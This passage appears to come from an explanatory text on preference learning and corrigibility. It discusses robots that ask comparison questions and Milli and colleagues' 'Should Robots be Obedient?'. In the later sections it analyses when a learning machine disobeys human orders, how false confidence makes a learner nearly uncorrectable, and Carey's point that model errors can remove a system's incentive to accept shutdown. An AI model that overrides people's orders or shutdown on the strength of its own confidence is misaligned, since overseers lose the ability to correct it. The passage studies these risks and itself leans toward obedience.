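It then chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights. These usually differ in the neglected features, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about them. A standard learner would use its first few questions to correct unjustified conclusions. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, the new method recovered 13 per cent more reward after five questions and 11 per cent more after ten.

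The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and these explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. People found the explained questions easier to answer, though they did not significantly prefer them overall. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others.

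In simulations where only one feature was neglected, explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance then declined as it asked more questions. A person who judges only the distance to people reveals nothing about how to trade that distance against the laptop's safety.

The method also depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot wrongly decides that the teacher neglected a feature, it throws away good information and starts out worse than it should. The researchers gave the robot the correct groups in the user study, so the study does not show how well people would do with a robot that made this mistake.

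### When to follow an order

People can also correct a learner without waiting for a question. Suppose a machine has a plan with an estimated 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to someone and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth 2 units on average. If the machine first lets the person stop it, and the person judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, the expected value rises to 5.5. An uncertain machine designed to help has a good reason to accept correction, because the person has information it lacks.

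Suppose the machine is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is then worth 9.98 and letting the person decide is worth 9.49, because the person is more likely to stop a good plan by mistake than to catch a bad one. The machine should go ahead if its confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a wrong model, it will ignore the person's judgment, the only signal that could have prevented the harm.

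Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this with a person who gives orders and a robot that can disobey them. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's reward function. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model that acts on its average estimate of the reward does at least as well as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they behave the same way, which happens when the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

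In the canteen example, a machine that overrules the regular's orders of dish B because its model treats them as slips helps if the model is right, but does harm if the regular had a good reason for each order.

False confidence can make a learner almost impossible to correct. Suppose the learner from the pond guides the walker at the stream, where it prefers the detour, and the walker tells it to go straight across. It would agree only if its estimate of the penalty for falling in dropped from 80 to below 50, but it treats the order as one of the slips its model expects about 5 per cent of the time. If it fits one penalty to all the walks and orders together, it will need about 26 such orders to change its mind after watching 100 walks at the pond, and about 2,600 after watching 10,000.

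A learner that had allowed for any belief from 0.05 to 0.2 at the pond would still consider penalties from 20 to 80 possible. If it spread its credence evenly over that range, it would expect to lose 5 units on either route at the stream, so the first order would be enough to decide which route it took.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey objected in 2017 that a value-learning system can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if its designers make an error in the set of reward functions it considers. He argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working, rather than on the whole model of human preferences being right.

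Milli and colleagues agree that errors in the model matter, but find that their effect depends on the type of error. A robot whose model lacks some of the person's features obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that always obeys. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore suggest giving robots too many features rather than too few. The drawback is that extra features give the robot more ways to misinterpret the same behaviour, as the spinning arm did with joint speed.

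"Should Robots be Obedient?" also recommends that a robot act on the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, instead of on an average of reward functions weighted by credence. Such a robot takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how often people make mistakes. It will also follow nearly any first order, because it can usually find feature weights that make that order the best choice. If it can't, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should be more obedient.

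For example, suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. No weights make the middle action strictly the best, since any weights that make it better than one of the others make it worse than the other. A person who orders the middle action must therefore care about something else. At the stream, however, the order to go straight across passes the test, because any penalty below 50 makes that the best choice. A learner that met the walker there for the first time would obey, but the learner from the pond refuses because of what it has already wrongly inferred.

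Milli and colleagues argue that requiring machines to obey has its own dangers. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. A separate shutdown mechanism of the kind Carey favours is compatible with this, because stopping is usually safer than carrying out a mistaken order, although it is less safe when a car is in the fast lane.
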